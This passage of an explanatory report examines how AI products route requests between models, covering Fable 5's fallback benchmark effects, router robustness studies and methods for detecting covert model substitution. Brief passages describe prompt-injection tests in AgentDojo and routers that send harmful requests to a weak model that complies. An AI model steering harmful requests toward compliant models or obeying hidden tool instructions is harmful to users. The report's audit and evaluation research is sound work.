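One was Mercor, a company that publishes tests of professional work. In Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 had solved 65.5% of the software tasks in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* put the new figure at 54.8%. The June result had a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance could account for some of the drop. But the loss was concentrated in one kind of task, which makes chance a poor explanation for most of it:

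| Mercor's tests | June release | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from system logs and similar data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work (APEX-Agents) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged harmless debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 stayed in first place, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. On debugging tasks, it now had about one fewer success in every five than its June score suggested.

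The other group, a benchmark project called BridgeMind, found a much larger drop in debugging than Mercor's 19 points. Its score for Fable 5 fell by 60 points, from 86.2 to 25.9, according to the personal blog Rentier Digital. BridgeMind gave zero to any task that moved to Opus 4.8, even if Opus 4.8 fixed the bug, and 9 of the 12 tasks in one debugging set moved. The two groups used different tasks, but this scoring rule probably explains much of the difference.

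Mercor's figure is more useful to a programmer who only wants working code, while BridgeMind's is more useful to someone who pays Fable 5's higher price and wants to know how often Fable 5 itself answers.

### "With fallback" as a label

Artificial Analysis includes the fallback in the model's name on its page, "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)" (Artificial Analysis), where "max" is the highest reasoning effort. When it revised its index in mid-June, it again labeled the model's new score of 60 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" (Artificial Analysis). The score fell from the original 64.9 because the index had changed.

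Later labels are less consistent. In July, Artificial Analysis compared "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)" with "Claude Opus 5 (max)". Opus 5 had nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code (Anthropic). The Opus 5 label doesn't show whether another model answered any of the tasks. Artificial Analysis labels Opus 5.5 "max with fallback", which doesn't show which model took over or how often.

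Artificial Analysis also changed the unit it uses for the fallback rate. In June it counted fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, while in September it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1. These figures do not necessarily mean that fallbacks became less common, because fallback tasks may be shorter than others. For example, if 8 of 100 tasks are short science questions that go to a fallback model and take 1,000 tokens each, and the other 92 take 2,000 each, the fallback rate is 8% of tasks but about 4% of tokens.

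Other leaderboards don't label fallback. Snorkel AI, which supports Agents' Last Exam, lists Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on its other benchmarks by name, sometimes with the software they ran in. Readers can't tell from these entries whether fallback was off, never occurred, or contributed to the score.

Testers now usually mention fallback, but they haven't agreed on how to score or count it. Vals AI's report *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) comes closest to a usable standard. It gives two scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 85.02% with fallback to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 and 79.03% with every task that used fallback counted as a failure. It also reports that 23 of the 267 tasks used fallback. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 tasks it handled alone (86%), and that 16 of the 23 tasks with fallback succeeded (70%).

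## Experiments on whether tests of routing hold up

A test score for a routed product is useful only if it predicts how the product will handle requests that weren't in the test. Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, come from 267 tasks under one routing policy. Several research groups have studied whether such results hold up when the requests are of a new kind, another model takes over halfway through a task, or the operator changes a setting. Most used routers they could build or download, so their findings apply to ChatGPT and Claude only by analogy.

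### New kinds of harmful request

A router can try to reduce harm by predicting which candidate model is least likely to give a harmful answer to each request. Evaluators usually compare such a router with the best single model, because a company could use that model for everything. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how evaluators pick that model. In at least one major benchmark, LLMRouterBench, they pick it in hindsight, using the results of the test. No company could do this, because it has to choose a model before the requests arrive. The "false floor" is the level of harm that this hindsight choice achieves, which can be lower than any company could have reached by picking one model in advance.

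Bhatti and Vaddina mainly used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Two AI judges had rated the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. They trained a simple router that uses the words of a request to estimate how likely each model is to answer harmfully, then picks the model with the lowest estimate. During training, they tuned how much the router should adapt to each request instead of relying on each model's average. They tried this with all 44 models and with random pools of two, three and five.

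The requests were divided into training and test sets in two ways. A random split puts all seven categories of harm in both sets, so the test requests resemble the training requests. The other split keeps whole categories, such as copyright, out of the training set.

Under the random split, choosing the single model with hindsight made little difference. It lowered the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points in pools of two and by 3 points with all 44 models, and the router still did better on average at every pool size. The table shows the share of harmful answers when the test categories were new.

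| Candidate models | Single model picked in hindsight | Single model picked beforehand | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks bad compared with the model chosen in hindsight, but slightly better than the model a company could have picked beforehand. The 0.0% is an extreme case, because even a perfect router could not have beaten it. With 44 candidates, each test set had at least one model that happened to give no harmful answers, although no model did so over all 393 requests.

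With new categories, almost none of the router's small advantage came from routing, because the tuning nearly always led it to send every request to the same model. In pools of two it used both models in only 0.5% of trials, and in larger pools it never used more than one. The wording of a request predicted much less reliably which models would answer harmfully. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.86 under the random split and 0.65 with new categories. A developer who tested such a router only on familiar kinds of attack could see a clear benefit that might largely disappear with unfamiliar ones.

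The size of the effect varies a lot. Only three of seven sets of safety tests met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had recorded beforehand, and the effect was large only on the HELM data. When they left out the copyright requests from that data, the extra advantage of hindsight under new categories fell from 4.1 to 1.1 points in pools of two models. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points under the combined ratings but 1.2 points under one judge's ratings alone. They also found that LLMRouterBench's method did no harm with that benchmark's own 20 models. The study shows that a change in the kinds of request can reverse the conclusion about a router, but it reveals little about how often this happens.

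Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that evaluators state which kinds of request they held out, pick the single-model baseline using only the training data, and report any hindsight comparison separately. They also ask evaluators to publish the result for each request so that others can redo the comparison. Harm should not be the only measure. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

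### Replaying a recorded agent run

A router that chooses a model once, before the work begins, can't react to a danger that appears later. Bhatti and Vaddina show this with AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads through its tools. A perfect router that chose at the start would have lowered the harm rate by at most two points, partly because one model already resisted almost all the attacks. Switching models during the task might help more, but they didn't estimate this because each run in their data used a single model from start to finish.

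*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tests what goes wrong when evaluators use recorded model runs to judge routers on agent tasks. Many router benchmarks record each model's answer to each question once, then look up the answer of whichever model the router picks. This works for single questions because every model gets the same question. But in an agent's task, each action affects what the agent sees next. Suppose model A lists the files in a project, opens one and edits it. If model B had taken over after the listing, it might have opened a different file and made a different edit. The rest of A's log would then not show what happened after the switch.

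Gonuguntla ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using either a small model (Qwen3-4B) or a larger one from the same family (Qwen3-14B). At 30% and 70% of the way through a run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the project's state and let the other model continue with the full record of earlier steps. In a control, the original model continued from the same point, which showed how much runs vary without a switch. The experiment included about 900 runs in total.

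After an early switch, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time. When the original model continued, its first command differed 35% of the time with the small model and 6% with the larger one. Replaying the log would have meant judging 92% to 97% of the steps after an early switch against a situation that never occurred.

In one set of runs, neither the small model nor the larger one fixed a bug labelled django-11163 when working alone, but the larger model fixed it after taking over the small one's work, whether it took over early or late. An evaluator using the logs of the solo runs would have predicted that this switch would fail.

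Gonuguntla also built an evaluator that used the new model's own recorded run to predict the result of each switch. Its predictions matched the live results about 97% of the time or more, but only because nearly every run failed. The evaluator was wrong in all five cases where it predicted a success or one occurred, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

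Five cases are too few to estimate how often replay gives the wrong result, and the models were weak, solving at most 3% of the bugs on their own. The evidence that live steps differ from the recorded ones is much stronger, because this happened in all six sets of runs.

### Taking over another model's work

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models on the same set of bugs, in 58,000 runs. They paired a cheaper and a stronger model from the same company and switched between them at seven points. The table gives the share of bugs fixed when the new model received the full history. Each row covers only tasks still unfinished at the switch, so the scores for a model working alone differ between rows.

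| Switch during the task | Cheaper model alone | Stronger model alone | With the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Switching from the cheaper model to the stronger one recovered less than half of the difference between their scores. With the Claude models, discarding the cheaper model's work and starting again with Opus 4.7 would have fixed more bugs, at $0.90 per task instead of $1.61. The score with a switch fell at different points between the two models' separate scores for different pairs, so a tester could not have calculated it from those scores alone.

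The results also depended on what the new model received. When Ganz and colleagues kept Luna's code edits but deleted the record of how it had made them, Sol's success rate after the switch rose from 67.5% to 79.7%. When the switch went from Sol to Luna, deleting Sol's record made the results worse. A provider's choice of what to pass on can therefore change a product's score even if the router and models stay the same. Anthropic's API passes Fable 5's partial answer to Opus only when the developer uses streaming.

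The cheaper models did better when they continued a stronger model's work than when they did the whole task themselves. Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score fell more than expected when Opus 4.8 took over tasks. If the same pattern holds there, the kind of task the classifiers flagged is a more likely explanation for the drop than the handover itself.

Switching models can also affect an ordinary conversation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which came from another. They tried every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. One test adds instructions over three turns, such as a required format or length, and the final reply must satisfy all of them. Success rates ranged from nearly 8 points lower than when the final model wrote the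 whole conversation (Claude Haiku 4.5 following GPT-5-nano) to 13 points higher (GPT-5-nano following Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Most of the changes were small. On that test, 18 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, though chance alone would produce about four. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn. They also recommend having the new model continue past conversations, and comparing the results, before changing a fallback. This avoids the main fault of replaying an agent's log, because the new model writes a fresh reply. But it tests only the first reply after a switch, and ChatGPT's safety rerouting could switch back to the original model on the next message.

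### Difficulty or subject matter?

Capability routing depends on the router recognising which requests are difficult. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) found that some routers mostly recognised a request's subject rather than its difficulty. The paper tested three of Ong and colleagues' RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The questions included sums with a single arithmetic operation and easy programming problems, chosen so that the weak model could answer them as well as the strong one could. The table shows how often each router still picked the strong model.

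| Router | Simple sums | Easy programming problems | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 70% | 24% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64% | 7% | 10% |

The RouteLLM routers sent nearly all mathematics and programming questions to the strong model, even the easy ones. Amazon's routers sent most of the easy programming questions to the weak model but about two-thirds of the simple sums to the strong one.

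Tests with harmful requests show how a router can make a product less safe while saving money. The RouteLLM routers chose between GPT-4o, the strong model, and Mistral-7B, the weak one. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded harmful requests, and Mistral complied with all of them. The matrix factorisation router sent 96% of these requests to Mistral, so about that share would have received a harmful answer, compared with 50% if the model were chosen at random. Most of the requests sent to Mistral closely resembled examples in the router's training data. The router may have sent them there because voters on Chatbot Arena had preferred a model that answered such questions to one that refused.

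This finding shows that a developer can't assume a router will keep dangerous requests away from weak models, but it's too limited to establish that routers in general send them there. This part of the study used only 50 harmful requests, the models are now old, and the results for Amazon's two routers differed widely.

Users can word a request to influence which model a router chooses, so results for one phrasing may not hold for another. Wording also varies among people who aren't trying to influence the router. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) examines whether routers that estimate difficulty from features such as sentence length treat some styles of English differently.

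### Changing the budget but not the models

In Kassem and colleagues' tests, moving the router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to 0%. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found a similarly large effect from changing a router's spending limit per request. They used RouterBench, which contains recorded answers and costs for 11 models. When they raised the limit, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, the most expensive model. A perfect router that chose the cheapest of the equally good answers would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of the questions.

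The routers did this even on the questions they had trained on, so unfamiliar questions can't be the whole explanation. On about 95% of the test questions, models with different prices did equally well. Lai and colleagues found that most types of router they examined gave expensive models a higher average score, whatever the question. When the models were equally good, that advantage tended to decide the choice, unless the budget ruled out the expensive model.

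In these cases the user gets an equally good answer and the operator overpays. One setting can also change which model answers nearly every request, which matters more for validation. The product's average score on a quality test might hardly change, while its refusals, or its behaviour on subjects outside the test, could become those of a different model. Customers make a related change when they switch Foundry's router from Cost mode to Quality mode, though Lai and colleagues didn't test that router.

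Routers can also end up picking the cheapest model for almost every question. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes three versions of a router that almost always picked the smallest candidate. They made the right choice for 79.3% of the questions on the main test because the smallest model was the right choice for that same share. Removing some of the information the router used, such as question length, made almost no difference. On a set of medical exam questions, the router's answers were right 39.2% of the time, while picking the best model for each question would have achieved about 83%. A tester who didn't check how often the router picked each model could easily take the 79.3% as evidence that it worked.

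### Testing the whole product

Using fresh requests has some of the most direct support among the practices suggested by these results. Bhatti and Vaddina measured what happens when whole categories of harm are new. *SeLMRoute* (2026) reports that capability routers also became less accurate on datasets left out of their training. Applying this to commercial products is an inference, since outsiders don't know their training data. A tester of such a product would probably have to write new requests or collect ones that people made after the router's release.

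Good evidence also supports running multi-step tasks live, at least for coding agents. For conversations, the evidence covers only the last reply, so it is of little use for judging a long exchange in which a distressed user moves back and forth between two models.

Kassem and colleagues' results support reporting scores by type of request and by model, because an average over all their questions would not have shown which models received the harmful ones. Moslem and Kelleher similarly criticize scores that combine errors and cost, because these can't separate a mistake that only wastes money from one that gives the user a wrong answer. A single ranking can also hide weaknesses. In *RouterArena* (2025), which ranks commercial and open routers, Microsoft's Azure router came first overall but ninth for robustness, and GPT-5 had no robustness rank.

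The case for testing a complete consumer product, including its usage limits, fallbacks and memory of earlier conversations, rests mainly on inference, because none of these experiments compared such a test with separate tests of the product's parts. The experiments do show that the choice of model depends on the request and that switching models changes the work that follows. Separate tests of each model would miss both effects.

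The case for repeating the tests after a policy change is also partly an inference. The experiments with thresholds and budgets show that a setting can redirect most requests, but they used research routers, and Lai and colleagues also used recorded answers. Mercor's repeat test of Fable 5 after its classifier changed is closer to what a customer would need.

A repeat test can require many requests. In the invented example from the first section, cutting model A's share of traffic from 30% to 10% raised the product's failure rate from 4.5% to 5.5%. A tester who compared only the overall failure rates would need about 7,400 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A tester who knew which model gave each answer could look only at the fifth of requests that moved from A to B, where the failure rate rose from 1% to 6%. About 210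 of those would be enough, which means sending roughly 1,050 requests in each round. This works only if the product identifies the model behind each answer or the tester can find out some other way.

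## Finding out from outside which model answered

Changes in routing are much easier to detect when the tester knows which model wrote each answer. Anthropic's API supplies this information for Claude Fable 5, but many services return only text, or text with a model name that customers can't check. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests designed to identify a model from its answers. Most of these tests are meant to catch a seller who secretly swaps in a cheaper model on some or all requests. Routers are harder to test because they divert requests based on what each request contains.

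### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put questions such as "Who are you?" to several open models, 500 times each. The answers named only the model's family and developer, for example Gemma and Google DeepMind. The models correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A router's candidates often belong to one family, so such answers wouldn't distinguish a full model from its mini version. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves much less accurately.

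A model can also take on another model's identity from text in the chat history, which matters whenever a second model takes over partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines this effect and proposes having the official model answer the same history several times and comparing the results. With closed models, this method caught a disguised substitute 81% of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine model with a long history about 6% of the time. It requires several official calls for every answer the tester wants to check.

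The service itself writes the model name in an API response. The name is the best evidence a customer can get if the provider is honest and its software works, but a reseller can put any name there.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to compare a service with a trusted copy of a model, called the reference, without trying to identify which model answered. The tester sends both the same prompts with the same settings, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

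To compare two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues line them up and count the positions at which they have the same token. Let s(P,P) be the average count for two reference answers, s(Q,Q) for two answers from the service, and s(P,Q) for one of each. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is

**MMD = s(P,P) + s(Q,Q) − 2 · s(P,Q)**

averaged over the prompts. Suppose, in an invented example, that pairs from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions and mixed pairs match at 17. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If both sources were the same model it would be close to zero, apart from chance. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. A real value above 95% of the shuffled ones is significant at the usual 5% level.

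In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia for the model to continue, and about ten answers per prompt from each source. With these 250 answers per source, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It always detected swaps between different models, except within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75% for pairs such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. This exception matters for products such as GPT-5, whose router chose among closely related models.

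Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint's answers differed from those of Meta's Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity used another model, since compression or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

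### Partial substitution

Cai and colleagues examined whether the MMD test can detect a provider that substitutes a model on only some requests. They mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed version of it. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

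This is partly because the MMD is a squared distance. If a provider substitutes another model on a random share ε of requests, the expected MMD is ε² times its value under full substitution, so substituting on 20% of requests gives 4% of the full value. The substitute was also very similar to the original, so a swap to an unrelated model would be easier to detect at the same substitution rate.

Their other methods did no better against compressed models. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Comparing token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next token, gave a stronger signal. But these probabilities also shifted slightly between hardware and software set-ups, and comparing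 them requires a trusted copy of the weights. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's returned none.

A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and reserve the advertised model for them. A router might produce the same result without any intent to deceive. For example, if a tester had used simple sums to check a product built on a RouteLLM router, almost all the answers would have come from the strong model, however often the weak one answered other questions.

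### Better detectors in 2026

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a test called IRIS that asks the service for random digits or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. A classifier learns these habits from known models and marks a response as atypical if the advertised model would rarely have produced it. Let f be the share of atypical responses from the service, a the share from the advertised model and q the share from a known substitute. The estimated rate of substitution is then

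**ε = (f − a) / (q − a)**

If 2% of the advertised model's responses are atypical, compared with 62% of the substitute's and 8% of the service's, the substitute is probably answering 10% of requests. The service's rate is 6 percentage points above the advertised model's, and the substitute's is 60 points above it, so the substitute's share is 6/60.

For the median pair of commercial models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed about 64 queries to detect reliably that a substitute model was answering 5% of requests, and 16 when it was answering 20%. A stricter test, with the false-alarm rate fixed in advance, used 80 queries. It detected 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of batches with no substitution. These two rates exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related models, because they were too similar to tell apart.

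Honest providers also differ. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies serving the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart because of differences in compression and software. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to tolerate such variation. They run the advertised model on their own computers and measure how unlikely each word of the service's answers is according to that model, compared with what would be expected if the model had written them. They then find the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of words) that best explains the whole batch. They count the answers that are still much less likely than expected, and compare that count with the counts from the same model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, they raised an alarm if more than seven of 200 answers were this unlikely.

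The table shows how often they caught different substitutes for that model, using 200 requests.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family (short answers) | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling (short answers) | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release (short answers) | 9% | 33% | 73% |
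| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform (long answers) | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The MMD test, which Mei and colleagues recalibrated to allow for the same legitimate configurations, had no power to detect 10% substitution in their short-answer trials. Their own method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and needed a few minutes on one graphics processor. The method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 or Claude. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT add instructions too, so a test like this would probably flag them even if one model answered everything.

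Some methods detect that a model has changed without identifying it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and track the average probabilities returned with it. They report that this detects a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A customer could run it every hour to learn when a pinned model changed. But repeating one prompt tests only one path through a router, and the method works only where the API returns probabilities.

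Substituting a different model on every request is now fairly easy to detect. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. In the experiment, the test caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 controls that used the claimed model.

### Resold access

Substitution also happens outside experiments. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying where their answers come from. Many customers live in countries where the official API isn't available. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed.

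Researchers audited 24 endpoints from three shadow APIs, which are services that resell access to AI models. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety paper based on a shadow API could understate or overstate how harmful the official model is.

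The three services were popular and offered many models, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution rather than proof. They add that an endpoint that passes in one period could use a different model in the next.

### When the diversion depends on the request

The main calculations behind IRIS and API-TAIL assume that a provider substitutes another model at random, with the same probability for each request, but a model router chooses based on the request's content. When ChatGPT was sending distressed users of GPT-4o to another model, a tester who asked for random digits would probably have reached GPT-4o every time. The test would then have detected no substitution, even if every message about suicide was going to another model.

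A content-based router is easier to detect than a random one if the test includes prompts that the router diverts, but it is hard to know which prompts those are. Suppose a router always diverts the same fifth of the prompts. The MMD for those prompts has its full value, so the average over all prompts is 20% of that value, compared with 4% for random substitution at the same rate. Analyzing each category of prompts separately would make the difference clearer still.

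A tester who doesn't know which requests the router diverts can draw requests at random from ordinary use. If the router diverts a share d of requests, the chance that n independent requests include no diversion is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one diversion, this must equal 5%, so the tester needs about 3/d requests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Share of requests diverted | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one diversion |
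|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About one in ten audits of 200 requests would contain such a message. At the June 2026 limit of 160 messages every three hours, a Plus subscriber would need more than four days of continuous use to send 6,000 messages.

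Sending 6,000 requests makes it likely that the sample contains a diversion, but the tester still has to recognise it. If the detector spots the substitute in only half of its answers, the tester needs 12,000 requests. If a single suspicious answer counts as an alarm, keeping the overall false-alarm rate across those requests at 5% means the detector can wrongly flag at most about one in 240,000 genuine answers. None of the detectors above comes with evidence of an error rate that low.

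The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If a service keeps a conversation on whichever model it has switched to, as Anthropic's apps do, sixty messages in one conversation may count as only one independent request. Outsiders also rarely have a random sample of real messages. Mei and colleagues drew many of their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely that collection matches current traffic.

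Targeted testing needs far fewer requests. If the router diverts every message in a category, one message is enough, and if it diverts half of them, five messages give a 97% chance of seeing at least one diversion. A tester could divide requests into, say, 20 categories and start 60 separate conversations in each, or 1,200 in total. If the router diverts at least 5% of messages in a category, the 60 conversations in that category would very probably include a diversion. But this method misses any category the tester hasn't thought of. Lex's affectionate message to "Nexus" went to ChatGPT's safety model, and few auditors would have thought to include a category for such messages.

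Recognising the model is also harder in sensitive conversations, because every model answers a question about self-harm differently from one about cooking. A tester might end a distressed message with a request for eight random digits, so that the message triggers the router and the digits help identify the model. This could work if the classifiers were trained on digits that each model produced after similar messages, since the earlier text may change them.

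### Claude's misrouted requests

Providers can miss a routing fault in their own product. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. In one, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens.

The fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended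 to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried its changes on small groups of users, but the evaluations missed what users were complaining about. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the company had relied on noisy evaluations. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

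The low misrouting rate in early August makes the failure less surprising. At 0.8%, a tester would need about 375 independent requests for a 95% chance of getting even one misrouted answer. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure), the fault would have lowered a benchmark score by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect the smaller drop. An evaluation on a separate test server would have missed the fault entirely. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

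Anthropic describes the fault as a problem with servers and doesn't say that another model answered, so the name "Sonnet 4" in the response may have been correct throughout. To check whether a validated configuration is still in place, a customer needs to know about the server set-up as well as the model.

Something similar happened in 2026, according to techtrenches.dev, a software engineering blog. It reports that Anthropic wrote that April that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues" behind a decline in Claude Code. The blog also describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day and showed no change up to 23 October. Repeating a fixed set of questions is a good way to notice a change that affects all traffic, but it doesn't show how a router treats other kinds of request.

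In late 2025, users of Perplexity, an AI search company, complained that it was answering with a different model from the one they had selected. remio, a vendor's blog, calls this silent substitution and says users suspected the company of cutting costs, but this is weak evidence about which models answered or why. *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO*, published by heise, covers an earlier dispute over Perplexity's automatic mode. In that dispute, chief executive Aravind Srinivas denied that cost was the reason for the mode and said it was about choosing the model best suited to the answer. His explanation fits an automatic setting, but it wouldn't justify replacing a model that a user had selected.

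### What a provider could prove

Most of these difficulties disappear if the provider cooperates. Its logs can cover every request, so an auditor with access to them could count the diverted 0.05% instead of sending thousands of messages to find one that was diverted. A log of each request's time, model, server type and routing policy version would be enough for counting, without the conversations themselves. To judge whether the router diverted the right messages, the auditor would have to read some of them, which raises the privacy problem that Anthropic's engineers ran into. The auditor also has to trust that the provider recorded everything correctly.

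A provider could go further and attach a signed record to each answer, with the model snapshot, the policy version and a digital fingerprint of the text. The signature would show that the record came from the provider and that nobody had altered it since. This would be especially useful against resellers, who couldn't forge OpenAI's signature on an answer from a cheaper model. Signing takes very little computing, so the main obstacles would be agreeing on a format and giving up some commercial secrecy. A provider could still sign a false record. That would leave lasting evidence against it, but the evidence only helps if someone can later show that the record was false.

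Trusted hardware addresses that weakness. Some processors can run software in a protected area and issue a certificate, signed with a key built into the chip, that identifies the code and the model weights inside. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the number of tokens produced per second fell by about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, tokens per second fell by 15%. The slowdown under heavy load looks acceptable, though results may differ for the largest commercial models, which run across many chips. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to publish the fingerprints of the approved weights and software so that the certificate can be checked against them.

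Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove even the need to trust the hardware, but producing them is far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. That model is less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model in the hardware test.

A certificate for each candidate model would show which weights produced an answer, but not why the router chose them. To show that, the provider would also have to run the router and its thresholds in protected hardware. The router's fingerprint would then change every time the provider retrained it or moved a threshold. The fingerprint of a continuously trained router, like the one OpenAI described in 2025, could change very often, but customers would at least have a dated record of each change.

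## Medical devices: what would have to stay fixed

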